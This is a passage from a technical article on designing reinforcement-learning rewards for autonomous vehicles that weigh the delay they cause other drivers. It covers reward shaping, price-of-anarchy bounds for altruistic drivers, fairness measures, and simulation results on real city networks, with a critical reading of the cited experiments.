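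The added term can create a worse equilibrium even where the user equilibrium and the system optimum coincide. If drivers A and B, from the section on difference rewards, are both selfish, the only equilibrium is for each to take the nearer road, which is also the best arrangement. But when both are on the farther roads, a driver who switches saves 5 minutes and delays the other by 10, so at any β above 0.5 the added term makes this a second equilibrium. The proof can't rule this out for other networks, so the check of all 1,024 combinations is the stronger evidence.

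A narrower guarantee does hold if the reward uses plain seconds. An AV's own travel time plus β times everyone else's is equal to

(1 − β) × own travel time + β × total travel time

If an arrangement is both a user equilibrium and the system optimum, no single vehicle can lower its own travel time or the total travel time by switching routes. The arrangement therefore remains an equilibrium at any β between 0 and 1, though other equilibria may also appear. When β is above 1, this formula gives the AV's own time a negative weight, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 2025 experiments, which used tanh.

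### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

A designer who wants only to speed up learning can use potential-based reward shaping, which gives agents extra rewards as hints and provably keeps the equilibria of any game. Extra rewards without this guarantee can teach an agent the wrong behavior. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) recounts an example in which researchers wanted a program to learn to ride a bicycle to a destination, but it learned to ride in circles because they gave it a bonus for every moment it stayed upright.

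Potential-based shaping prevents this by taking every bonus back. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for situations that seem promising. This potential is a hint from the designer, unlike the potential of a congestion game, which follows from the travel times. When the agent moves from situation s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

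Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the extra reward is the rise in potential, so an agent that goes round in a circle gains no extra reward overall because it returns to the potential where it started. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the extra rewards over a whole run add up to minus the potential of the starting situation, whatever the agent does in between.

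Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result from one agent to many. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the total reward of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so the best ones stay the best. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so the equilibria don't change, however many agents receive the shaping. The proof doesn't require the agents' interests to agree. *ARMS* (2026) states the general principle that any change to the rewards that preserves every agent's best responses also preserves the equilibria.

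*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that an added reward without the potential-based form may change the equilibria in some games. Such a reward can still leave them unchanged in a particular game, as external cost did on the yield network.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated both results in a small game. One agent first chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a situation where both agents must pick one of two actions. They get 10 if their choices match and −10 otherwise. The experiment ran 100 times, with 100,000 rounds per run.

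| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match in 72% of runs |
| Potential-based, encouraging a match | To match in every run |
| Potential-based, encouraging a mismatch | To take the safe reward |
| Ordinary bonuses, highest for a mismatch | To mismatch |

Matching and taking the safe reward are both equilibria of the original game, but mismatching isn't, so the worst a misleading potential could do was lead the agents to the safe reward. The ordinary bonus of 30 for a mismatch, by contrast, outweighed the loss of 10, so the agents learned to mismatch. After 2,000 rounds, agents with the helpful potential were already more likely to match than agents without shaping ever became.

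For the ten commuters, this guarantee is a drawback. A designer could give the bypass a potential of 5 minutes, so that an agent gains 5 when it enters the bypass and loses 5 when it arrives. This may encourage agents to try the bypass early in training, but the day's total reward is still −10.5 on the bypass and −10 on the direct road, so all ten commuters eventually return to the direct road. No potential can lead selfish agents to the five-and-five split, because that split isn't an equilibrium of the selfish game.

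Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues showed that a designer can change the goal and speed up learning at the same time by adding potential-based shaping to a difference reward. On a version of the beach problem, the shaped agents settled 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone, and they reached a better arrangement. But the potential assigned each agent to a section in a nearly ideal pattern, so the designer had already supplied much of the solution. With a poor potential, the agents did worse than with the difference reward alone.

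In a second method, Devlin and colleagues rewarded each agent with the system's score plus a shaping term whose potential is the system's score without that agent. This method needs no hints from the designer and keeps the equilibria of the game in which all agents share the system's score. In the single-step beach problem, it outperformed the system's score alone but not the difference reward. They recommend it where a designer must guarantee that the equilibria stay the same, and note that difference rewards must alter the equilibria in some problems.

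The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2025 paper makes. Adding external cost to the reward speeds up learning on the yield network without changing the equilibrium, but it does change the equilibrium for the ten commuters, where self-interest and the common good conflict. Psarou still writes in the 2026 doctoral summary that the equilibria "are preserved". Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2026) leave out that claim in *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima* and note that the two optima rarely coincide in complex systems. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* describes the earlier result only as faster learning on a toy network where the two optima did coincide. In its own tests on city streets, AVs chose different routes as the social weight rose.

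## How much weight to give other people's time

The social weight β is the largest number of minutes an agent will add to its own trip to save everyone else a total of one minute. At 0 the agent is selfish and ignores other people's delay. At 1 it gives their delay the same weight as its own, and at 2 it gives their delay twice the weight. Below 0 the agent is spiteful and will accept a slower trip if that delays others enough. These meanings hold only if the reward uses plain travel times, without the tanh in the 2025 formula of Psarou and colleagues.

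Theorists use two scales for this weight. In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) give each driver a cost of (1 − β) × own travel time + β × total travel time. This equals own travel time plus β times everyone else's, so their β is the one defined above. Other papers multiply the driver's own time by 1 − θ and everyone else's by θ. On that scale, θ = 0.5 gives the two equal weight and corresponds to β = 1, while θ = 2/3 corresponds to β = 2.

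### Too little weight and too much

A commuter takes the direct road when n + β(n − 1) is below 10.5, where n is how many of the ten commuters would then be on that road, including the one choosing. The table shows where the commuters settle.

| β | Range of β with the same result | Drivers on the direct road | Total minutes for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.06 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.19 | 9 | 91.5 |
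| 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.58 | 7 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 1.37 | 5 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 1.38 to 2.16 | 4 | 79 |
| 10 | above 8.5 | 1 | 95.5 |

A weight of 0.5 saves 19.5 of the possible 22.5 minutes, because the first drivers to leave a crowded road help the others most. Any weight from 0.9 to 1.37 gives the best split, so the designer doesn't have to set it to exactly 1.

Setting β too high increases total travel time because the total also includes the time of the driver who gives way. With a β of 2, the fifth driver counts the direct road as 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 minutes and takes the bypass instead. That driver's trip is 5.5 minutes longer and the other four save a minute each, so the total rises by 1.5 minutes. With a β of 10, a driver will take the bypass even to save one other person a single minute, making their own trip 8.5 minutes longer. The total stops rising at 95.5 minutes only because a driver alone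 on the direct road delays nobody and has no reason to leave.

Spite changes nothing in this example, since all ten selfish drivers already take the direct road. If the bypass took 7.5 minutes, seven selfish drivers would use the direct road and the total would be 71.5 minutes. Ten drivers with a β of −0.5 would all use the direct road, leaving the faster bypass empty. Each would spend 10 minutes driving and count the 9 minutes of delay to others as a gain of 4.5, so the trip would seem to take 5.5 minutes. The total would be 100 minutes.

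### When each driver is a negligible share of traffic

In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, Chen and Kempe (2008) studied traffic with so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects it. Each driver's cost for a road is the travel time plus β times the marginal-cost toll. If every driver's β is at least b, where 0 < b ≤ 1, the price of anarchy is at most 1/b for any network and any start and end points. The result requires only that each extra vehicle add at least as much to a road's total travel time as the one before.

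The proof is short when everyone has the same β. Traffic settles where it minimises β × total travel time + (1 − β) × potential, as it does with a toll set too low. The potential is never negative and never more than the total travel time, so this mixture lies between β times the total and the total. Since the equilibrium minimises the mixture, the mixture is no larger there than at the system optimum, so β times the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total.

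If travel times rise linearly with traffic, Chen and Kempe found a tighter limit:

4 / (3 + 2β − β²)

When travel times rise linearly with traffic, the total travel time is at most 4/3 of the best possible total if drivers are selfish. The limit falls to about 1.07 if drivers give the delay they cause others a weight β of 0.5, and to exactly 1 if β is 1. An example with two roads reaches the limit for a β of 0.5. The first road takes a time equal to the fraction of drivers on it, and the second always takes 1.5. When everyone is on the first road, each driver counts 1 for the trip and 0.5 for the delay to others. This equals the 1.5 on the second road, so nobody gains by switching, and the total is 1. The best split puts three quarters of the drivers on the first road, for a total of 0.9375.

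The same formula covers spite, where β is negative. The limit is about 2.29 at a β of −0.5 and grows without bound as β approaches −1. A driver with a β of −1 would stay on the first road even if the second took no time, because the delay caused to others would exactly make up for the driver's own.

### When each vehicle counts

With whole vehicles instead of a continuous stream, more concern for others can make the worst case worse. Chen and colleagues credit the main result to Caragiannis and colleagues (2010), who found that for linear travel times the price of anarchy is

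(5 + 4β) / (2 + β)

It rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 3 when β is 1, the same limits that apply without tolls and with marginal-cost tolls.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which three drivers each have a short route and a long one. At a β of 1, the network has three main roads that take 2 minutes per user and three side roads that take 1 minute per user. A short route uses one main road and one side road, and a long route uses two main roads and one side road. If all three drivers take their short routes, nobody shares a road and each trip takes 3 minutes. If all take their long routes, every main road has two users and each trip takes 9 minutes.

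From there, a driver who switches to the short route joins both of the others on one main road and one of them on a side road. Switching shortens the driver's own trip from 9 minutes to 8 but adds a minute in total to the others' trips. A selfish driver switches. The other two then also gain by switching, and all three soon have 3-minute trips. A driver with a β of 1 gains nothing from the first switch, so the three can remain at a total of 27 minutes instead of 9.

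Chen and colleagues explain that a driver who cares about more people has more reasons to stay on their current route. More arrangements therefore become equilibria, including bad ones, but the best equilibrium should also improve. They prove that for linear travel times, the best equilibrium takes at most 2/(1 + β) times as long as the optimum.

The network also matters. If every driver chooses one road from the same set of parallel roads, as the ten commuters do, the worst case improves from 4/3 to 1 as β increases.

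| β | Negligible drivers, worst case | Whole vehicles, worst case | Whole vehicles on parallel roads, worst case | Whole vehicles, limit for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.8 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for parallel roads assume that every driver settles on one road. Suppose instead that ten drivers each pick at random every day among ten identical roads, and that a road's travel time is 1 minute per driver using it. Their expected total travel time is 19 minutes, compared with 10 if each took a different road. But no driver can do better by favouring one road, since all ten are equally crowded on average, so random choice is an equilibrium at every weight β from 0 to 1. Learning agents may still drift away from it, because once one road becomes slightly less popular, they have a reason to prefer that road.

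In *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2021) found that on a single network, the case a designer cares about, total travel time at equilibrium never rises as β goes from 0 to 1 if each driver is a negligible share of traffic. The same is true for linear travel times if a few large users can split their traffic over several routes. Milchtaich warns that a rising price of anarchy doesn't prove that more altruism slows traffic, because it describes the worst network for each β, and that network can change as β changes. In the three-driver example, the main roads take 1 + β minutes per user, so each β has its own network.

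In slides for a talk of the same title, Milchtaich gives an example in which the total cost to three such users falls from 9.69 at β = 0 to 9 at β = 1/3, and stays there as β rises to 1. When users can't split their traffic, a bad equilibrium may exist only at high β, as in the three-driver network. Milchtaich also identified a condition on the available routes that rules this out, so a designer could in principle check beforehand whether a network meets it.

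Bilò and Vinci (2024), in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, change whose delay a driver counts. Someone announces a recommended route for every driver, and each driver counts the delay they would cause if all the others followed their recommendations. This helps drivers A and B, who in an earlier example were stuck on each other's nearer road. If both are told to take their nearer road, A counts the 10 minutes that staying on Q would add to B's trip if B followed the recommendation. Moving to P would delay nobody in that case, so A moves, although B is still on P.

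When the recommendation is the system optimum and travel times are linear, the worst-case limit falls from 2.5 at a β of 0 to 1.6 at 0.5 and 1 at 1. It then rises to 2 at a β of 2 and equals β from there on. A weight above 2.5 therefore has a worse limit than selfishness, which is the same overshooting as with the ten commuters, on a larger scale. The drawback of recommending the optimum is that someone must first compute it, which is hard for a large city.

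### Some altruists among selfish drivers

So far every driver has had the same β, but AVs will share the road with people who choose for themselves and who may differ from one another. Inverse describes an MIT team's proposal for driving apps to offer an optional route that relieves congestion, which some drivers would take and others would ignore. Chen and colleagues proved that on parallel roads, when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by the average β. For a given average, their more detailed upper bound is lowest when all drivers have the same β and highest when some are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish.

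On other networks, such a mixture can be worse than having no altruists. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculated by how much. In this model each driver is a negligible share of traffic and has a β of either 0 or 1. The network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side, which excludes the link in Braess' paradox. Drivers may differ in which routes are open to them. If travel times rise with at most the pth power of traffic, the mixture can take up to

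1 + p × (the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares)

times as long as the same traffic would if everyone were selfish. The harm is greatest when the two groups are equal. The factor is then 1.5 for linear travel times and 3 for the fourth power that engineers commonly use. For comparison, selfish traffic takes at most 1.33 and 2.15 times as long as the optimum in those two cases.

A version of the example in Brown's proof has five AVs, five human drivers and three parallel roads. The slow road always takes 17 minutes and is open only to the AVs. The side road always takes 10.5 minutes and is open only to the humans. Both groups can use the middle road, where each trip takes 2 minutes multiplied by the number of vehicles on the road. If everyone is selfish, the AVs take the middle road in 10 minutes each and the humans take the side road, for a total travel time of 102.5 minutes.

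Now the AVs get a β of 1.

1. One AV moves from the middle road to the slow road. It loses 7 minutes and saves the other four AVs 2 minutes each, so the total falls by a minute.
2. The middle road now takes 8 minutes. A human on the side road can join it and arrive in 10 minutes instead of 10.5, and does so.
3. The middle road is as crowded as before, so another AV leaves, and another human takes its place.
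4. This continues until all five AVs are on the slow road and all five humans are on the middle road. The total is 135 minutes.

Each AV took a route that was 7 minutes slower to save others 8 minutes, but humans who already had a good alternative then switched to the route it had left, gaining only half a minute each. The external cost in the AV's reward was correct only for that day, before the humans switched. The simulations of Psarou and colleagues leave out this reaction.

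The example depends on the side road being closed to the AVs. Brown reports from earlier work with Marden that altruists never raise total travel time on parallel roads that are open to everyone, but they can on more complicated networks, even when all drivers have the same routes. The conditions for harm are common in cities, where vehicles have different origins and destinations and so usually have different possible routes. However, these limits describe the worst network, not a typical one. In this model, drivers who ignore a marginal-cost toll have the same effect as selfish drivers, so tolls can cause the same harm.

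### Trading total time for more equal trips

A lower β also makes trips more equal. When β is 1, commuters on the bypass take 2.1 times as long as those on the direct road. When β is 0.5, they take 1.5 times as long, and total travel time is only 3 minutes higher. A designer might accept the extra 3 minutes to narrow the gap.

*Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for whole vehicles. It measures unfairness as the longest travel time divided by the shortest among travellers with the same origin and destination. If travel times are linear, this ratio can approach 3 at the system optimum but can't exceed it. Suppose one traveller takes more than three times as long as another. If the slower traveller switched to the faster route, each road on it would gain at most one user. The slower traveller's new trip would take at most twice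 the faster traveller's old time, and the added delay to others on the route would total at most that same old time. The switch would therefore add less travel time than the slower traveller's old trip took, so the total would fall, which is impossible at the optimum.

For travel times that rise with the dth power of traffic, the limit is 2^(d+1) − 1, or 31 for the usual fourth power. The best user equilibrium has a smaller limit, 2^d, and its total travel time is at most d + 1 times the optimum. Gollapudi and colleagues then tested centrally chosen routes on New York City's road network, using artificial trips adjusted until travel times matched those on online routing platforms. Their routes were fairer than those of simpler methods, with about the same total travel time. The test shows that a city can balance fairness and total travel time, but it doesn't show which β would do so, because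 a central program chose the routes instead of agents with a set β.

### Whether travel times can be added up

Total travel time counts every minute equally, whoever spends it. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, object that this assumes people's costs are comparable, which may not be true. Measuring a driver's costs in different units or adding a constant to them doesn't change the driver's choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether ten minutes matter more to one person than to another.

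Adding a constant to every travel time changes the price of anarchy. If the ten commuters all had to drive for 20 minutes before reaching the fork, they would choose between the two roads exactly as before, but the totals would be 300 minutes at equilibrium and 277.5 at the optimum, and the ratio would fall from 1.29 to 1.08. External cost would stay the same, because it is a difference between two days and the 20 minutes cancel out. It still requires a choice about how much each person's minute is worth, and a β of 1 weights all minutes equally.

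Shilov and colleagues propose measuring each traveller's saving relative to the cost at which that person would stay at home. A planner who considers everyone's units comparable can combine these savings by adding them. One who doesn't can multiply them, because changing one person's units then doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes. A planner concerned with the worst-off traveller can look only at the smallest saving.

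These rules disagree even about the ten commuters. Suppose each would stay at home rather than travel for 20 minutes, so that a commuter's saving is 20 minutes minus the travel time. The sum of the savings is largest with five drivers on the direct road, as before. Their product is largest with six, which requires a β between about 0.58 and 0.9. The smallest saving is largest with all ten there, because the longest trip is then 10 minutes instead of 10.5. The selfish outcome is therefore best under that last rule, and β should be 0.

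In a small example by Shilov and colleagues, one traveller cares more about time and the other more about distance and money. A toll of 4 on the congested road raised the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086 when they added the two travellers' savings, lowered it from 1.134 to 1.057 when they multiplied them, and left it at 1.143 when they counted only the smaller saving.

They also simulated 14,178 trips in Zurich by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers, with the same toll per kilometre on every road. When they added the groups' savings together, raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 Swiss francs per kilometre made traffic considerably more efficient. When they looked only at the group with the smallest saving, no toll in the tested range was better than having no toll. This disagreement between the two rules is more useful than the toll amounts, which may reflect the units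 of the model, since a few hundredths of a centime per kilometre would hardly influence a real driver.

The proposal has its own difficulty, because the designer must know how long a trip people would accept before staying at home. If the commuters' limit were 11 minutes instead of 20, multiplying the savings would put seven drivers on the direct road instead of six. Nobody observes these limits directly, whereas a simulator reports every vehicle's travel time in seconds. A designer can therefore reasonably choose to minimise total travel time, but this is still a choice about whose time matters. The reward of Psarou and colleagues, for instance, sums over vehicles, so a minute's delay to a full bus would count the same as a minute's delay to a car with one person.

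## Tests on real street networks

Adding external cost to the reward can help only if AVs can learn good routes, which is already difficult for selfish AVs on real streets. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) built the Urban Routing Benchmark (*URB*), a benchmark for routing algorithms with 29 real street networks and realistic travel demand. They ran four standard algorithms on three of the networks, those of Saint-Arnoult and Provins in France and Ingolstadt in Germany. In each run, human drivers first spent 200 days settling on their routes. Then 40% of them switched to selfish AVs, which learned for 6,000 days and drove for another 100 days with their policies frozen.

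The IPPO and IQL algorithms train each AV separately. MAPPO lets the AVs pool information during training, and QMIX combines their individual estimates into a prediction of how the group will do. COeXISTENCE-PROJECT's *Urban Routing Benchmark*, the software's home page, gives results averaged over five runs. The table shows the average trip time in minutes for all vehicles, including human-driven ones, so every row covers the same trips.

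| How the AVs choose routes | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AVs, all drivers human | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IPPO | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.41 |
| IQL | 3.36 | 2.91 | 4.46 |
| MAPPO | 3.35 | 2.93 | 4.45 |
| QMIX | 3.24 | 2.96 | 4.50 |
| At random | 3.38 | 2.93 | 4.45 |
| Always the fastest route on empty roads | 3.15 | 2.81 | 4.29 |

All four algorithms made traffic slower than it had been with human drivers. In Ingolstadt, three of them did no better than choosing routes at random. A rule that always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads beat every algorithm in every town. The one partial success was QMIX in Saint-Arnoult, where the AVs were faster than human drivers in four of five runs. The fifth run must have gone badly, because the AVs averaged 3.21 minutes over all five, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

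A comparison of two rewards on these networks therefore tests how well the AVs learn as well as what they want.

### Ten AVs in Saint-Arnoult

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports the first test of external cost on a real network. The map of Saint-Arnoult has 1,289 junctions and 2,011 stretches of road. Each of the 111 vehicles had three possible routes, and ten of the vehicles became AVs. The AVs learned for 300 days with UCB, an algorithm that favours routes it has seldom tried, and then drove for ten test days. Their reward was the version that passes each delay through tanh, with the social weight β set to 0.3. According to Psarou and colleagues, the user equilibrium and the system optimum differ on this network, so AVs could be seen giving way to others here, unlike on the two-route network with the yield sign.

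The table gives total travel times in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets. The last row is the first minus the second.

| | Selfish AVs | AVs that count delay to other AVs | AVs that count delay to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 vehicles | 27,493.92 (15.55) | 27,494.81 (2.96) | 27,488.84 (0.74) |
| The 10 AVs | 1,855.05 (2.55) | 1,851.31 (1.58) | 1,847.85 (3.37) |
| The 101 human drivers | 25,638.87 | 25,643.50 | 25,640.99 |

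When the AVs' rewards included delay to everyone, the total fell by 5.08 seconds. That is about 0.02%, or a twentieth of a second per vehicle, and a third of the standard deviation among the selfish runs. The AVs together saved 7.2 seconds, while the human drivers lost about 2. If the AVs had been giving way to the humans, they would have lost time and the humans would have saved it.

One AV accounts for nearly all of the saving. Its trip, the longest of the ten, shortened from 400.33 to 393.24 seconds. Of the other nine AVs, five had shorter trips and four had longer ones, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Psarou and colleagues stress that six of the ten AVs had shorter trips, but two of those six saved less than 0.2 seconds, which is within the variation between runs.

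The small effect is unsurprising because the reward was almost selfish. With tanh and a weight of 0.3, an AV that holds up five vehicles for several seconds each loses 1.5 seconds of reward, on trips that last between two and seven minutes. That can decide between two routes of nearly equal length, but little else. The spread of the total changed more noticeably, falling from 15.55 seconds to 0.74. A small penalty that breaks ties might well make AVs settle on the same routes in every run. But the runs were short and Psarou and colleagues do not say how many there were, so this too is only a hint. The shorter version of *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, presented in May 2026, gives the same totals but leaves out the figures for individual AVs.

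### Hundreds of AVs in Ingolstadt and Provins

The tests published in October 2026 are much larger. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* covers two networks:

| | Ingolstadt | Provins |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 850 | 2,173 |
| Stretches of road | 1,426 | 4,216 |
| Vehicles | 1,035 | 523 |
| Different pairs of start and end points | 306 | 517 |

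Each vehicle had four possible routes. Humans drove all the vehicles for the first 300 days. Some vehicles then became AVs, which trained for 10,000 days and then drove for 100 test days. Psarou and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They varied the share of AVs and gave the most detail for 40%, or about 414 AVs in Ingolstadt.

The AVs learned with REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Each AV learns separately and has its own probability of taking each route. After a trip, the algorithm adjusts these probabilities in proportion to the reward, so routes with better rewards gradually become more likely. The reward uses delays in plain seconds, so β means the same as in the theory.

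In these tests, selfish AVs trained with REINFORCE made traffic in Ingolstadt slightly faster, whereas the four algorithms in the benchmark runs had slowed it by 5% to 7%. The different algorithm, the longer training or the settings could explain this.

The next table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed compared with the days before the AVs arrived, with standard deviations in brackets. The figures for a weight of 0.2 are approximate because Psarou and colleagues give them as rounded differences from the row above.

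| β | Human drivers | AVs | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.66% slower (0.19) | 3.74% faster (0.75) | 0.50% faster (0.41) |
| 0.1 | 1.06% slower (0.17) | 3.79% faster (0.71) | 0.88% faster (0.39) |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% slower | about 2.5% faster | about 0.4% faster |

Selfish AVs gained partly at the expense of the human drivers, but probably not entirely, since total travel time also fell. The simulated humans choose among their routes with fixed probabilities, so they sometimes take a slow one that an AV can learn to avoid.

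With a weight of 0.1, the human drivers lost about a third less time. If the average trip takes 4.21 minutes, as in the benchmark, each driver lost 2.7 seconds instead of 4.2. The difference is 0.60 percentage points, more than three times the standard deviation in either row, so it is unlikely to be chance, even with only three runs.

The evidence for the other two columns is weaker. Psarou and colleagues write that the AVs "are also better off when acting socially", but the AVs' gain rose by only 0.05 points, about an eighth of a second per trip, and the standard deviation is more than ten times as large. The AVs did no worse on average, which is useful, but these results don't show that they did better. The improvement for all vehicles, 0.38 points, is about as large as its standard deviation, and nearly all of it comes from the human drivers.

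The standard deviations may make the overall result look less certain than it is. They hardly change from one reward to the next, and the standard deviation for all vehicles is as large as it would be if humans and AVs did well or badly in the same runs. Much of the spread may therefore come from something that differs between seeds and affects both groups, such as which drivers become AVs. If each seed was used once with each reward, comparing the two rewards seed by seed would remove that part of the spread. Psarou and colleagues say that the effect was consistent across replications, AV shares and both cities.

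The Ingolstadt tests covered at least three positive weights, and only the lowest clearly beat selfish AVs on total travel time. Reporting the best of several settings tends to overstate its advantage. New runs with fresh random seeds at a weight of 0.1 would settle whether the advantage is real, and would need only modest computation compared with the original experiment.

AVs with external cost in their reward chose different routes from those without it. As the weight on that cost rose from 0 to 0.5 in Ingolstadt, fewer AVs took the second route on their list and more took the first, third or fourth. Each of the 306 pairs of start and end points has its own list, so the shift doesn't show which roads the AVs avoided.

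In an earlier experiment, reported in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the drivers in a city network with AVs and gave the AVs a reward based on one of six objectives, from altruistic to malicious. The effect on the other drivers varied greatly with the objective, and some objectives were harder to learn than others.

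### Why more weight made traffic slower

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 in Ingolstadt improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 points, but worsened it by 1.3 points for the AVs and 0.5 points for all vehicles. At 0.5, the results for the AVs and for all vehicles were worse still. In Provins, raising the weight to 0.5 and then to 1 also helped human drivers and hurt the AVs. At a weight of 1, total travel time was worse too.

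In Ingolstadt, traffic was already getting slower at a β of 0.2. The theory in the previous section suggests that, bad equilibria aside, total travel time should not rise until β is above 1.

Generosity can't explain this. At a weight of 0.2, an AV should give up a second only if that saves others at least five. But when the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the AVs lost about nine seconds for every second that the human drivers gained, if the average trip is equally long in both groups. Drivers who overvalue other people's time, like the commuters with a weight of 10, would knowingly make such a bad trade, but AVs with a weight of 0.2 would not. Either the AVs were stuck in an arrangement that none of them could improve alone, or they had not learned which routes gave them the highest reward.

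Psarou and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so what follows is inference.

**Noise.** In Ingolstadt, an AV's external cost is a sum of 1,034 differences between two simulated days. Removing one car can shift the gaps in traffic behind it, so that a car several streets away catches or misses a green light. Suppose such chance effects make each of the other vehicles about a second faster or slower, independently. The sum then varies by about 32 seconds, the square root of 1,034. This adds about 3 seconds of noise to the reward when the weight β is 0.1, 6 when it is 0.2 and 16 when it is 0.5. An AV's own travel time is a much clearer signal, but it counts for relatively less as the weight rises. External cost also varies for reasons other than chance effects like these, because the human drivers draw new routes every day and the other AVs are learning, which is again the problem of learnability.

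Noise of this size should average out if an AV tries every route often enough. If it tried each of its four routes 2,500 times and averaged the rewards, an error of 6 seconds per trip would shrink to about an eighth of a second. But REINFORCE does not try routes equally often. Once a few rewards that are high by chance have made one route likely, the AV seldom takes the others, so an early mistake can last. Occasional jams would make this worse, because removing one car from a jam can change the total by many minutes, and the 2026 reward has no tanh to limit the effect.

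**Inferior equilibria.** A higher weight can keep a bad arrangement stable, as it did for drivers A and B, and hundreds of AVs in a city can block one another in far more ways than two drivers can. This would fit the figures, because AVs in a bad equilibrium can lose a lot of time while helping the humans very little. It doesn't explain why the AVs would learn such an equilibrium at a weight of 0.2 but not at 0.1. The worst-case limits for whole vehicles rise only slowly with the weight, and they can't be used to predict the outcome in a particular town.

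Each AV learns independently while the other 413 are also changing their routes. If twenty AVs share a crowded road, they may all learn over the same days that using it lowers their rewards, and too many may leave. Selfish AVs have this problem too, but a higher weight on external cost makes each AV's reward depend on more of the others. Akman, Psarou and colleagues conclude in their benchmark slides, *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, that independent learning "does not scale", and they list large populations and assigning credit to individual agents among the open problems.

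**Limited training.** The AVs trained for 10,000 days at every weight. A higher weight makes rewards larger and more variable. REINFORCE changes the probabilities in proportion to the reward, so a higher weight also makes these changes larger unless the program rescales the rewards. Training settings that suit a weight of 0.1 may then make the changes too large at 0.5.

The error in external cost that arises when AVs react to earlier vehicles is easier to dismiss as a possible cause. An AV sees travel times only from earlier vehicles with the same start and end points. The 523 vehicles in Provins have 517 different pairs of these points, so hardly any AV has an earlier vehicle to observe. Total travel time there still got worse at a weight of 1.

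Provins has half as many vehicles as Ingolstadt, and the weight could be set higher there before total travel time increased. This is consistent with noise or the number of learners causing the increase, but it is weak evidence because the two towns differ in many other ways. Noise that leads the AVs to commit to poor routes too early seems the most likely explanation, because it doesn't depend on any special feature of the street network and gets steadily worse as the weight rises.

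A fairly small amount of extra simulation could distinguish bad equilibria from bad learning. After training, a program could switch each of the 414 AVs to each of its three other routes, one at a time, and recompute that AV's reward. Each test day would require 1,242 route changes, with one new simulation for each, since the day without the AV is the same whichever route it takes. Repeating this for 100 days would take about 124,000 runs, 3% of what the training took. If hardly any AV could improve its average reward by switching, the AVs had reached a bad equilibrium. If many could, they had not finished learning, and lower noise or longer training might bring the improvement that the theory predicts.

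The program could also reduce the noise itself by averaging several reruns with different seeds, though computing time would grow in proportion to the number of reruns. Or it could count delay only to vehicles whose routes come near the AV's own, much as Wolpert and Tumer left weak and distant effects out of the comparison. This needs no extra simulations, but it would miss delay that spreads along a queue into other streets.

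### Rewarding only some of the AVs

To reduce the number of reruns, Psarou and colleagues add external cost only to the rewards of the AVs that affect traffic most, and leave the others selfish.

1. They choose 800,000 different combinations of routes for all the vehicles, using several sampling methods to make the combinations varied, and simulate each one.
2. For each vehicle and each of its four routes, they average the total travel time over all simulated days on which the vehicle took that route.
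3. The vehicle's impact score is the standard deviation of these four averages.

For example, a vehicle scores about 32 if the total averages 262,000, 262,020, 262,060 and 262,080 seconds on the days when it takes its first, second, third and fourth routes. A vehicle whose choice makes no difference to the total would score close to zero. Most vehicles in Ingolstadt scored around 30, and a few scored much higher or lower.

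The score can mislead if the sampling links the choices of different vehicles. Some methods, such as Dirichlet sampling, draw a set of shares that add up to one. If one draw sets the shares of first, second, third and fourth routes for all vehicles on a given day, then on a day when one vehicle takes its first route, many others probably do too. The average then reflects the effect of all these vehicles, and those with little effect of their own get similar, inflated scores. This might be why so many scores are close together.

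The next table shows the results for Ingolstadt at a weight of 0.1. The benefit kept is the reduction in the human drivers' loss, as a share of the reduction when all AVs receive the new reward. The last column includes the 800,000 sampled days for the methods that need them.

| AVs with external cost in their reward | Human drivers | All vehicles | Benefit kept | Extra simulations, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
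| None | 1.66% slower | 0.50% faster | – | 0 |
| Random 10% | 1.60% slower | 0.54% faster | 10% | 0.42 |
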